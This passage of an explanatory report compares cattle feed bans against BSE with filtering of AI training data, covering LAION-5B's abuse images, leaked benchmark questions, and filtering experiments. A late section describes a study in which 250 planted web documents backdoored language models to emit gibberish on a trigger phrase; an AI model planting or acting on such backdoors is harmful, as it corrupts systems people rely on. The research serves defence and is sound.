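The FDA decided against requiring separate production lines because it expected that keeping cattle brains and spinal cords out of the feed supply would substantially reduce the remaining risk from cross-contamination. This would also reduce risks that separate lines could not. A farmer can give pig feed to cattle however carefully the mill made it, and the FDA admitted that compliance on farms was very difficult to assess. The agency also wanted to reduce the danger from poultry litter containing spilled feed, and from vacuum rendering,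 a process that a commenter had linked to BSE cases in Alberta.

The argument is strongest for mistakes on the farm, which mattered far more than contamination at mills in the Harvard simulation. But the simulation may have greatly underestimated contamination, so it probably undervalued separate production lines.

A harder question is whether the FDA removed enough tissue. A commenter who used the Harvard model predicted the following reductions in new BSE cases:

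| Material kept out of all feed | Predicted reduction |
|---|---|
| Brain and spinal cord of older cattle (the FDA's proposal) | 40–63 percent |
| The same tissues, plus the whole carcass of older cattle that died before slaughter, except muscle | 97 percent |
| The full list of specified risk material | 99 percent |

It may seem odd that removing the two most infectious tissues would prevent only about half of the cases. The commenter's range depended on how effectively renderers removed the tissues. Dead cattle would explain much of the gap. They are more likely to have BSE than healthy cattle at a slaughterhouse, and it is difficult to remove the whole brain and spinal cord from a carcass that has been lying in a field. Excluding the entire carcass avoids the problem. (The commenter's second option also banned vacuum rendering, but earlier results from the same commenter suggested that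 this made little difference.)

The FDA decided against excluding all dead cattle from feed because some regions might have struggled to dispose of so many carcasses. Its final rule excludes the carcass of an older dead animal unless the brain and spinal cord have been effectively removed. The agency also dropped its original plan to cover younger dead cattle. It considered these compromises acceptable because very few American cattle had BSE and the 1997 ban already provided the main protection.

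Other commenters wanted the remaining tissues banned too. One calculated that the 10 percent of infectivity outside the brain and spinal cord might amount to 780 doses, each enough to give an animal a 50 percent chance of infection. The objection is reasonable for a country with many infected cattle, but in the United States few if any were likely to reach a renderer. The country has had too few cases to tell whether the FDA's choice was right.

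None of the five tightened rules relied mainly on separate equipment, so there is less evidence about how well that approach would have worked than about tissue removal or a total ban.

### What the rules cost

After a feed ban, renderers may have to pay to destroy material they used to sell. *Economic Impacts of Feed-Related Regulatory Responses to Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy* (Mathews, 2008) reported that the price of American meat and bone meal fell from $431 a ton in April 1997 to $187 in March 1999. *Lasting Influence of BSE on U.S. Protein Feed Markets* (Mathews and Pompelli, 2008) put the fall over those years at 53 percent and attributed it to the 1997 ban.

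The ban was probably not the only cause of the $244 fall in price. A drought in 1996 had helped push feed prices unusually high, and some poultry producers had begun using less meat and bone meal because of the news from Europe. After the ban, the market split into pig meal, which farmers could still feed to cattle, and ruminant meal, which they could not. From 1998 to 2003, pig meal sold for only about $16 a ton more. That difference understates the ban's effect, because ruminant meal that could no longer go to cattle competed with pig meal for other buyers, but it is still much smaller than the $244 fall.

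Much of the cost of the 1997 rule was a transfer from renderers to pig and poultry farmers. The FDA estimated that the rule would cost renderers $171 million a year in lost product value and save the farmers $163 million through cheaper feed. Compliance would cost another $44 million, bringing the net cost to about $53 million a year. Mathews gives estimates of $3.2 to $4.7 billion a year for American beef export losses due to BSE. A government that thought a stricter ban would keep export markets open could easily justify the expense, regardless of the ban's effect on cattle.

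Extending a ban to all animals increases the need for replacement protein. The US agriculture department forecast that the EU's total ban would require an extra 1.5 million tons of imported soybean meal a year. One American study suggested that a similar ban in the United States could double the price of other protein feeds. Mathews thought this much too high, because by 2008 MBM made up less than 8 percent of the country's protein meal.

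Disposal was a problem under every strict ban. In Britain, the government's scientific advisers recommended against spreading protein from banned offal on land as fertiliser, though they considered the risk remote. American renderers had once collected dead farm animals for free, but later charged $100 or more for an animal they could not render into feed, if they took it at all. In Canada, the 2007 rule created more than 100,000 tons a year of material that firms had to dispose of in new ways, according to CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota.

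The Canada Gazette calculates that the brain and spinal cord of older cattle make up only about 1 percent, by weight, of the specified risk material that Canadian slaughterhouses and processors remove. The other 99 percent holds roughly a tenth of the infectivity, so much of the cost of the Canadian rule comes from trying to remove that last tenth.

### The European relaxation

The total ban also excluded pig and poultry protein, which does not transmit BSE unless ruminant material contaminates it. The European Commission therefore considered allowing pig protein in poultry feed and poultry protein in pig feed, and asked EFSA to update a 2011 risk assessment.

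Ricci and colleagues (2018) modelled one route of infection, in which ruminant protein contaminates pig or poultry protein that then accidentally gets into cattle feed. They estimated that the total infectivity reaching EU cattle this way was a quarter of the 2011 assessment's figure and too low to cause even one new infection a year. The rendering process they modelled does not reduce infectivity, so the low estimate does not depend on rendering.

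This was reassuring about the risk under the existing rules, but it did not fully show what would happen if they were relaxed, because contamination might increase once mills handled animal protein again. For that case, Ricci and colleagues estimated how much contaminated feed inspectors would miss, not how many cattle would become infected. They recommended physically separating ingredients and creating an EU-wide reporting system to give future assessments better data on how the controls performed.

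The EU relaxed the ban in September 2021, when Regulation 2021/1372 took effect. The regulation allowed pig protein in poultry feed, poultry protein in pig feed, and insect protein in both. Pigs and poultry still could not eat protein from their own species, and cattle still could not eat protein from either. The regulation also generally requires slaughterhouses, renderers and feed mills to handle only the permitted species, or to satisfy the authorities that they keep the materials apart. The EU therefore adopted separate facilities to relax a total ban safely, after the epidemic had almost ended.

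Great Britain had left the EU by then, so the change did not automatically apply there. Hill and colleagues described the same relaxation as a proposal and suggested first identifying where cross-contamination could occur in the feed network.

### Canada's proposal of 2026

In July 2026, Canada proposed a different relaxation. It would adopt the shorter American list, which keeps only the brain and spinal cord of older cattle out of all feed. The government expects a net benefit of about 14 million Canadian dollars a year. One slaughterhouse pays 10 cents a kilogram to send backbones to landfill and might instead sell them to a pet food manufacturer for 4 dollars.

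Separating the brain from the rest of the head would still be troublesome. The government surveyed ten slaughterhouses that handle about 80 percent of Canadian cattle, and only two planned to remove the brain so that they could use the skull. The other eight would keep treating the whole skull as high-risk, even though the law would let them exclude less. Seven of those would use the change only for easier tissues, such as the backbone and part of the intestine, and one would not use it at all.

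The government's risk assessments depend on safeguards such as keeping the tissues separate, tracing them reliably and preventing cross-contamination of cattle feed. The stricter rule was introduced because safeguards of this kind had failed. The proposal is still easier to defend than it would have been in 2007, because an infected animal is now much less likely to enter the feed supply.

American agencies told Canada in March 2026 that they had no scientific concerns. In May, officials from Japan, South Korea, Australia, the EU, Indonesia and Mexico said they needed further analysis before responding.

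## What audits find in training corpora after filtering

Feed inspectors could test only a tiny part of the feed that mills produced, and cattle soon ate the rest. A published training corpus is easier to audit in one respect, because anyone can search all of it, even years later. Such searches often find material that somebody tried to keep out. Two well-documented examples are illegal images in the LAION-5B dataset and leaked questions from the tests that researchers use to score AI models.

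### How excluded material stays in a corpus

Exact copies of a known file are the easiest to remove. A program computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of every file and deletes those whose hashes are on a list. But changing a single comma changes the hash, so the same article with a different page footer stays in. Reflection AI's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026) says that the company collected 245 billion web pages for its Beam language model and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. To find near-copies, it then needed another method that looks for documents that share many short sequences of text.

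Developers sometimes partly reverse the removal of near-copies. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French and English language models trained on a web corpus whose makers had removed near-copies, shrinking it by 80 percent. The team then showed the models a document more often if it had originally had many copies. This sensibly favours text that people found worth repeating, but it would also show the models a hazardous page more often if many sites had copied it.

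A permitted document can also quote a banned one. A filter that scores whole documents may pass a long, harmless article that contains one hazardous paragraph. Some classifiers process only the start of each document. To save computation, Godey and colleagues cut each document to 512 tokens, about a page, before their classifier scored its quality. That may be enough to judge writing quality, but a hazard filter built the same way would miss anything later in the document.

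Paraphrases and translations are harder to find because they may share no sequence of words with the original. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that after a developer deletes the exact questions of a test, reworded versions, fragments of solutions and online discussions can remain. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that also matches words of similar meaning, and lists 36 test items that only this looser search had flagged. The researchers checked these by hand and judged, in one case, that a text on the difference between direct and alternating current overlapped in meaning with a test question. A list of English terms will not match the same instructions translated into Hindi. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, include the web's many languages among the reasons filtering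 at scale is hard.

Recalled material can also survive in datasets that other people built from it before the recall. DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were two large collections of images of people, which their creators retracted after ethical objections. According to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), both remained widely available through file-sharing sites and in derived datasets, and researchers used them in hundreds of papers in the months after the retraction. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) recounts that during the pandemic, people made derived versions by adding masks to the faces, in order to improve facial recognition. It also notes that derived datasets can lose the warnings that came with the original, so a later user may not know that there was a problem. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) recommends putting the retraction notice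 on the page where people used to download the dataset, though this would not help a researcher who gets a copy from a colleague.

Finally, a model that has learned the material can write new text containing it, and another developer can train on that text. *Silicon Bureaucracy* includes such synthetic data in what remains after exact questions are removed. A list of hashes would miss this text because it is new, but a classifier that looks for a hazardous topic could still catch it if the text discusses the topic openly.

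### The LAION-5B dataset

LAION-5B was a list of more than 5.8 billion links to images on the public web, each with a caption. The non-profit organisation LAION compiled it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. LAION distributed only the links, so anyone training a model had to download the images themselves. Developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators. LAION had tried to exclude illegal material from the start, and said in *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (2023) that it had applied "rigorous filters" before releasing its datasets.

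In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the dataset contained many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), as well as new candidates that outside organisations then verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* put the total at 3,226 suspected instances, 1,008 of them externally confirmed. The researchers mainly compared image fingerprints with child-protection organisations' databases, and did not view the abuse content themselves. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the images came from a wide range of sites, including mainstream social media. Blocking a few notorious sites would therefore not have kept them all out.

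LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, along with every derived version it knew of and could reach, and urged users to delete or clean their copies. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports working with the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose lists held about 16 million hashes of known material. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 from Stanford. It also removed about 65 million other entries that its own filters flagged as suspicious, or roughly 29,000 for every known match. A stricter version left out 176 million entries.

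LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead by then. That is fair for material the organisations already knew about, but the real number could have been higher, because their lists omit images nobody had found yet and the hashes LAION used match only identical files. LAION concluded that current filters alone are "not reliable enough" and advised anyone who builds a dataset from the web to use such lists as well.

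The known links to abuse images made up about one in 2.6 million entries. That rate would probably be excellent for a filter meant to stop a model from learning a subject, but even one abuse image is too many.

Much less is known about other people's copies of the dataset. Stanford had warned that when no central authority hosts an open dataset, it is hard to clean the data or stop its distribution. LAION asked anyone still using the old version to switch to the new one, or to compare the two and delete whatever the new one lacked. It could not force them to do so, and it did not say how many copies remained.

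Recalling the dataset did not withdraw the models trained on it either. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reported that an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion remained easy to download until the week LAION released the cleaned dataset, more than eight months after Thiel's report. The company Runway then removed the model from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, calling this the planned retirement of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. Thiel praised LAION's improvements but wanted the remaining "tainted models" withdrawn as well. Taking down a download page makes a model harder to get, but Casper and colleagues point out that nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

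### Leaked test questions

Test questions are much easier to count in a corpus than dangerous biology, which is hard to define. Researchers score language models on benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers. If a model was trained on the questions, its score may overstate its ability, so many developers try to remove them from the training data. The questions are public, so outsiders can search an open corpus for any the developers missed.

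Benchmark questions are an imperfect stand-in for a hazardous category of data. Developers have an exact list of the questions to remove, which nobody has for dangerous biology. But they also have less motive to remove them, since leaked questions tend to make a model look better. Godey and colleagues say they chose not to remove test questions from their own corpus, partly because they would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not made extensive efforts to do so. A corpus may therefore contain many leaked questions because nobody tried very hard to remove them, not because filtering is impossible.

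Godey and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo, a family of language models whose training corpora are public. They looked for the exact text of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of school, university and professional subjects. They estimate that the first OLMo's corpus contained 1 percent of the questions and OLMo-2's contained 24 percent. One source was an ordinary educational website that had reproduced a large part of the electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations.

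The estimates contain errors in both directions. The search missed copies with different formatting. It also counted questions such as "Which of the following statements is true?", which could appear on a page unrelated to the test. But these errors affect both corpora, so they are unlikely to explain all of such a large increase.

### Quality filters that favour test questions

Godey and colleagues suspected that the increase came partly from a change of quality filter. Most web text is poor training material, so developers use a classifier to score each page and keep only the best. To test how such filters treat leaked test questions, the researchers mixed 35 of them into 99,965 ordinary web documents and had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

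The classifier used for OLMo-2, which comes from a public web corpus called DCLM, placed every item from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5 percent. If a filter keeps a fraction *a* of the leaked items and a fraction *k* of all documents, it multiplies the share of leaked items by

*a* / *k*.

A developer who kept only the top 5 percent of documents would keep all of these leaked items (*a* = 1, *k* = 0.05), so their share of the corpus would rise twentyfold. In a training run on a fixed amount of text, they would appear about twenty times as often.

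The classifier probably ranked the test items highly because its makers trained it to prefer instructions written by AI models and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Many of these consist of a short question followed by a clear answer, as test items do. The classifier behind FineWeb-Edu, another public corpus, scores text for educational value and also ranked the test items highly. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier to judge general qualities such as accuracy and clarity, and it did not noticeably favour them.

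The experiment was small, and each test item was a separate, neatly formatted document. A question inside a long web page might rank lower. The two OLMo corpora also differed in other ways, so the filter may not have caused the whole increase. But the result is a good reason to check what quality filters do to a banned category. The experiment included no papers on dangerous pathogens, but a clear, well-organised one might also score highly. If so, a developer who measured the residue before quality filtering could badly underestimate its share of the final corpus.

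### Searching for sequences of 13 words

Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, audited four public corpora for test items from 12 benchmarks. They sampled up to a million documents from each corpus and counted an item as matched if any 13 consecutive words from it appeared in the sample. The table gives the percentage of items matched.

| Corpus | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | Highest of the other nine |
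|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 11.25 | 4.91 | 1.39 | 0.29 |
| OpenWebText | 5.35 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| C4 | 3.14 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| DCLM | 3.07 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The high figures for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, are less serious than they look because the test gives the model a passage with each question, and finding that passage in a corpus does not reveal the answer. SciQ consists of science questions, so it is unsurprising that a corpus selected for educational value contains the most matches for it.

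For MMLU, the contrast with the earlier study is striking. Kim and colleagues matched 0.64 percent of the questions in DCLM, whereas Godey and colleagues found 24 percent in the OLMo-2 corpus, which includes DCLM. The studies used different matching rules, and OLMo-2's makers added other sources, but the main reason is probably that Kim and colleagues searched only a sample. Suppose, for illustration, that a corpus has a billion documents and a question appears in 12 of them. The chance that a random sample of a million documents contains at least one of the 12 is

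1 − (1 − 1/1,000)^12,

or about 1.2 percent. (Twelve is a realistic number. For HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses how a passage continues, Godey and colleagues looked up the items taken from the how-to site WikiHow. They found exact matches for 19 percent, typically with 12 occurrences each.) The sample was adequate for comparing corpora, which was what Kim and colleagues needed, but the low percentages do not mean that the full corpora contain few test questions.

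Both searches also miss paraphrases. Outsiders sometimes test whether a finished model has memorised a question instead, but *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) points out that these tests usually depend on exact wording too. To find reworded questions, researchers need the corpus itself. They typically use a program to find passages close in meaning, then have people or a language model judge them.

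### What developers disclose about closed corpora

Outsiders cannot audit a corpus that the developer keeps private. They have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish, even if anyone can download the finished model.

According to Reflection AI's report on Beam, an open-weight model, the company removes a training document if it contains at least 30 percent of the 13-token sequences in any test question on its list. The company calculates the percentage from the question's length, not the document's, so a question copied into a very long page still counts in full.

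Under this rule, the company removes a document only if it matches at least 15 of the 48 overlapping 13-token sequences in a 60-token question. A page that quotes up to 26 consecutive tokens of the question therefore stays. So does a paraphrase that changes only four evenly spaced tokens, because no 13-token sequence stays intact. A stricter rule would catch more of these pages but would also delete harmless ones that happen to share a phrase with a test.

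The report is much vaguer about harmful material. One paragraph says that automated filters removed "not safe for work" content and that the company deleted or redacted sensitive personal data. It does not say how much the filters removed, how often they were wrong or how much they missed. The company plans to add tailored detection of "individual harms" in the future, which suggests that it had no separate filter for subjects such as dangerous pathogens.

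Reflection AI reports that its blank-page detector found 96.5 percent of the blank pages among the scanned documents in its corpus and wrongly flagged 0.06 percent of clean pages. It gives no comparable figures for harmful content. Those would be harder to produce, since people disagree more about what is harmful than about what is blank. But without them, the report is as weak a guide to what harmful content remains after filtering as a feed mill's written cleaning procedure was to carry-over.

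Casper and colleagues note that the documents developers publish with their models often omit how much data was filtered out or how much computation the filtering took. This makes it hard for outsiders to find out why filtering appears to work for one model and fail for another.

### From a count to an effect

Even a complete search of an open corpus shows only what a model could have learned from it. Godey and colleagues tried to learn more by comparing ten models' scores on the MMLU questions they had found in the OLMo-2 corpus with their scores on the rest. All ten did better on the questions in the corpus. OLMo-2 itself scored 6.2 percentage points higher on them, which looks like evidence that the leak helped.

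But Llama-3.1, a model from a different developer, had an 8.4-point advantage on the same questions. Llama-3.1 may have learned the questions from the same websites. The questions may also have been easier, or the models' training data may have included the relevant facts in other contexts. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate these explanations.

The comparison could also underestimate the effect of a leak. *Soft Contamination* found that training a model on reworded test questions also improved its answers to other questions from the same benchmark. Leaked questions could therefore raise scores on both groups, and the difference would show only part of the benefit. To measure the whole effect, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without the material.

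## Training experiments that remove a category and leave some of it behind

Since 2025, several teams have removed a category of training data with an imperfect filter, or varied how much of it stayed in, and compared what the models learned. Most used a harmless category, such as medicine or Spanish, to stand in for a dangerous one. All the models were far smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026.

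### Removing hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained the largest filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained one model on the unfiltered corpus and the others on versions filtered with the word list, either alone or followed by the classifier. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the researchers used a little of the filtered text twice to replace what the filters had removed.

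The finished word list had 6,178 terms and removed 8.42 percent of the main corpus, or about 35 million documents. The filter's recall, the share of hazardous biology documents it caught, was 98 percent on a set of labelled documents. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that were about hazardous biology, was 44 to 58 percent, depending on the test set.

Recall may be lower on the open web. About nine in ten of the hazardous documents in the larger test set were scientific papers or AI-written versions of them, and the researchers had built the word list from similar papers. A news report about the same research might contain fewer of the terms on the list.

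The team then tested the models with four-option questions on biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they measured the probability the model gave each answer separately, without showing it the options together. Guessing scores about 25 percent on either version.

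| Filter for main corpus | Filter for final stage | Multiple choice (%) | Answers judged separately (%) | Average of general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Word list and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |
| Word list and classifier | Word list | 36.8 | 25.2 | 56.2 |

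When the models judged each answer separately, filtering reduced their scores to about chance. On multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 9 to 12 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered one. Some of that margin may come from eliminating implausible options. There is no sign that filtering damaged general ability. Three of the four filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered one on the general tests, and the fourth did half a point worse.

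The models learned almost none of these facts, even though the filter missed about 2 percent of the hazardous documents in testing. A stronger model might learn more from the documents the filter missed. The researchers stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the original test, and they say their models cannot compete with others of similar size.

### Removing words instead of documents

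A filter that removes whole documents can discard a history article because of one medical paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They wanted models that knew little medicine but as much as possible about everything else, including biology. Their classifier judged each token in context, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. During training, they either ignored the model's predictions of flagged tokens or went further and replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

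Fragments can matter. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on corpora from which they had removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens. They measured what the models had learned partly by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts a text. When token filtering and document filtering reduced the models' performance on medicine equally, token filtering left them better at biology.

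They also calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. Their largest model trained with token filtering and placeholders, at 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The 7,000 figure is probably an extrapolation, because the largest model in the series should have needed only about 900 times as much computation as the smallest. But token filtering would still have a clear advantage over document filtering even if that figure were considerably off.

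The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, and one model generated the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. The models' scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, although token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology.

The effect of filtering grew with model size. This is encouraging because larger models trained on proportionally more text, so if the filter's recall stayed the same, the largest model trained on about 30 times as many missed medical tokens as the smallest. However, the filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, only more slowly than the unfiltered ones. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

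To simulate a worse classifier, the researchers randomly flipped some of their best classifier's labels. Even a few errors weakened the filter considerably, and further errors did less and less additional damage. The best classifier itself disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens, so the experiment did not test what a nearly perfect filter could achieve. Real errors are also less random. A classifier that misses one branch of medicine entirely could leave a model competent in that branch but not in the others.

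A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by setting it to flag even slightly suspicious text, which raises recall but lowers precision. In these experiments, as models grew, stricter settings gave a better balance between keeping medical knowledge out and preserving other knowledge, probably because large models can learn other subjects from less text. The stricter settings also made every model somewhat worse overall.

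### How much the missed text teaches

If a filter misses some text, the model learns from it as it would from any other text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, looked for a way to make the model learn less from missed text. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted category. Training on text labeled as unwanted can change only that part, which they delete after training.

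The method also works on some of the text that the labels miss, because once the reserved part of the model has begun to specialise in the category, unlabelled text of the same kind mostly changes that part too. Deleting that part then removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled text.

The researchers tested this with short children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted category, and measured what remained with a quantity called leakage. They calculated it in three steps:

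1. They trained ordinary models on all the English text plus known amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish. This gave a dose-response curve for the language.
2. They trained a model with gradient masking while leaving 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. They then deleted the reserved part and measured how well the model still predicted Spanish.
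3. They looked up on the curve how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to predict Spanish equally well. The answer was 965,000.

The model learned as much Spanish from the 144 million undetected tokens as it would have learned from 965,000 tokens in ordinary training. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, here about 0.7 percent.

The figure applies only to gradient masking, so it isn't evidence that the data a filter misses is nearly harmless. After ordinary filtering, the model trains on missed tokens as it does on any others. Leakage is therefore 100 percent by definition, and the model learns as much from 144 million missed tokens as from 144 million included on purpose.

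In the same experiments, when an ordinary filter missed 1 percent of the Spanish text, about 7 million tokens, the resulting model was noticeably better at Spanish than one trained after perfect filtering. This is a harder test than most real filters would face, because Spanish made up more than half of the original text and the missed 1 percent was about 1.5 percent of what remained.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which suggests that masking might work even better at larger sizes. But these models were all tiny, and children's stories are simple. In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Masking again gave a better trade-off than filtering between removing biology and keeping other knowledge, but it needed about 5 percent more computation to reach the same general ability.

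### Training a model against the category

Instead of discarding the documents a filter removes, a developer can use them to train the model to predict such text worse. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical 20 percent of a corpus and trained a model on the rest. After every 50 normal steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the most medical documents, adjusting the model so that it predicted them worse.

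The researchers wanted to make medical knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen body of text. So they counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
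| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 |

Token filtering without suppression only about doubled the requirement at the largest size. The ratio's growth is promising because Glarou and Jaggi used gentler suppression on the largest model to protect its general ability. That model predicted general text almost as well as an unfiltered one, although it lost slightly more biology knowledge than with filtering alone.

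The barrier is still low in absolute terms. Two million tokens are about 0.01 percent of what the largest model had trained on, and all the models eventually caught up. The experiment used only one training run per model and did not systematically vary the classifier's quality.

Classifier errors in this method affect both the normal training data and the suppression set. A hazardous document that the classifier misses stays in the normal data instead of entering the suppression set. When the classifier wrongly flags a harmless document, the developer removes it from the normal data and, if its score is high enough, also trains the model to predict it badly.

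### Unsafe images

Of these experiments, only the one with Spanish stories varied the amount of residue while keeping everything else equal. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did the same for image generators in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on seven corpora containing different amounts of content that a classifier had labelled unsafe, including violence, nudity and hate imagery. They did not use illegal images. They then had each trained model generate 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content.

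| Images in corpus | Unsafe share (%) | Unsafe images in corpus | Unsafe pictures produced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.9 million | 1.2 | 96,000 | 20.6 |
| 8.2 million | 5.0 | 412,000 | 25.5 |
| 8.6 million | 9.6 | 829,000 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 1.2 | 12,100 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2 | 1,200 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 9.6 | 96,000 | 26.2 |

(The counts for 412,000 and 829,000 include duplicates, because the researchers repeated unsafe images to reach the higher shares.)

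At the largest scale, the more unsafe images the corpus contained, the more often the model drew them. Even when the researchers removed every image that the classifier had labelled unsafe, the model drew an unsafe picture 16.6 percent of the time, and a stricter filter lowered this only to 13.6 percent. The rate rose most steeply at the lowest levels of contamination. As with the cattle, the effect falls proportionally less than the dose. Cutting the unsafe share of the corpus by seven-eighths, from 9.6 to 1.2 percent, removes only about three-fifths of the increase over 16.6 percent.

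With safe prompts, between 0.5 and 1.5 percent of each model's pictures were unsafe, with no sign that contamination raised the rate. Contamination had an effect only when the prompts pushed towards something unsafe. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality. A model three times as large gave almost the same results at 0 and 1.2 percent contamination.

The share of unsafe images in the training data seemed to matter more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6 percent of generated pictures were unsafe when the corpus held 7.9 million images, and 26.2 percent when it held one million. Shrinking the corpus from 7.9 million images to one million while keeping the unsafe share at 1.2 percent made no statistically significant difference to the rate of unsafe pictures, although it removed seven-eighths of the unsafe images. The rate rose again in the smallest corpus,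 possibly because it had too little variety for the model to learn from.

Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge a complication in that a higher share of unsafe images always meant more exposure to them. Every model trained for the same number of steps, on about 25.6 million images counting repeats. A model with a corpus of 7.9 million images was therefore trained on each image about three times, and a model with a corpus of one million on each about 26 times. The same 96,000 unsafe images appeared about 310,000 times in the first model's training and 2.5 million times in the second's.

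To separate the effect of share from that of exposure, the researchers trained another model for twice as long on a corpus with 0.6 percent unsafe images. Doubling the exposure raised the result only from 18.4 to 18.8 percent, whereas doubling the share added 1.6 points. This supports their conclusion, but it is a single comparison at a low share. They accordingly claim only that share is what matters when the amount of training is fixed.

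### A constant number of poisoned documents

A large experiment with language models reached a seemingly opposite result. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) examines documents that an attacker might plant on the web to corrupt future models. In the main test, the documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared.

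Researchers trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more clean text. With 250 poisoned documents, the poisoning attack worked at every size. Those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. This twentyfold difference in share had almost no effect on the attack, but the number of documents did matter, since 100 were not enough.

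Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. In a related test, the planted behaviour slowly weakened when the team kept training a poisoned model on clean text alone.

If hazardous knowledge worked the same way, filtering would become less effective as training corpora grew. A larger corpus usually contains more hazardous documents, so a filter with constant recall would miss more of them. Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models would therefore need increasingly accurate classifiers for the same protection.

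### Why both results may hold

Souly and colleagues tested whether a model had learned a response at all, while Friedrich and colleagues measured how often a model produced unsafe pictures. A model that imitates its training data should produce such pictures more often if they make up a larger share of that data, but longer training on the same mixture need not change how often it does so.

Competition from clean data probably matters too. The phrase in the poisoning study was so rare in ordinary text that additional clean documents gave the model almost no examples that conflicted with the poisoned ones. By contrast, an image generator can often depict a prompt either safely or unsafely, and each safe image in the training data may make the safe depiction slightly more likely.

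Clean data can also keep a model from learning facts that appear elsewhere in its training data. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text and tested how many of the facts a model could recall. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25 percent or less of the mixture, but began to remember them above 30 percent. Below this threshold, more training hardly helped. At 20 percent, the model's score was still close to zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

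They attribute this to a model's limited room for knowledge, which it fills with whatever most improves its predictions on average. If a fact comes up rarely compared with everything else, storing it isn't worth the space. Larger models have more room, so their threshold is lower. The threshold also depends on how often each fact appears. When the researchers used fewer biographies and repeated each one more often, the models remembered more of them.

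This could explain why a few hundred poisoned documents are enough even for a large corpus. They teach one simple association, which takes up little room in the model. By contrast, the 320,000 biographies in the smallest model's mixture contained five facts each, or 1.6 million in all. Hazardous biology also consists of many separate facts, which may be why O'Brien and colleagues found so little of it in their filtered models.

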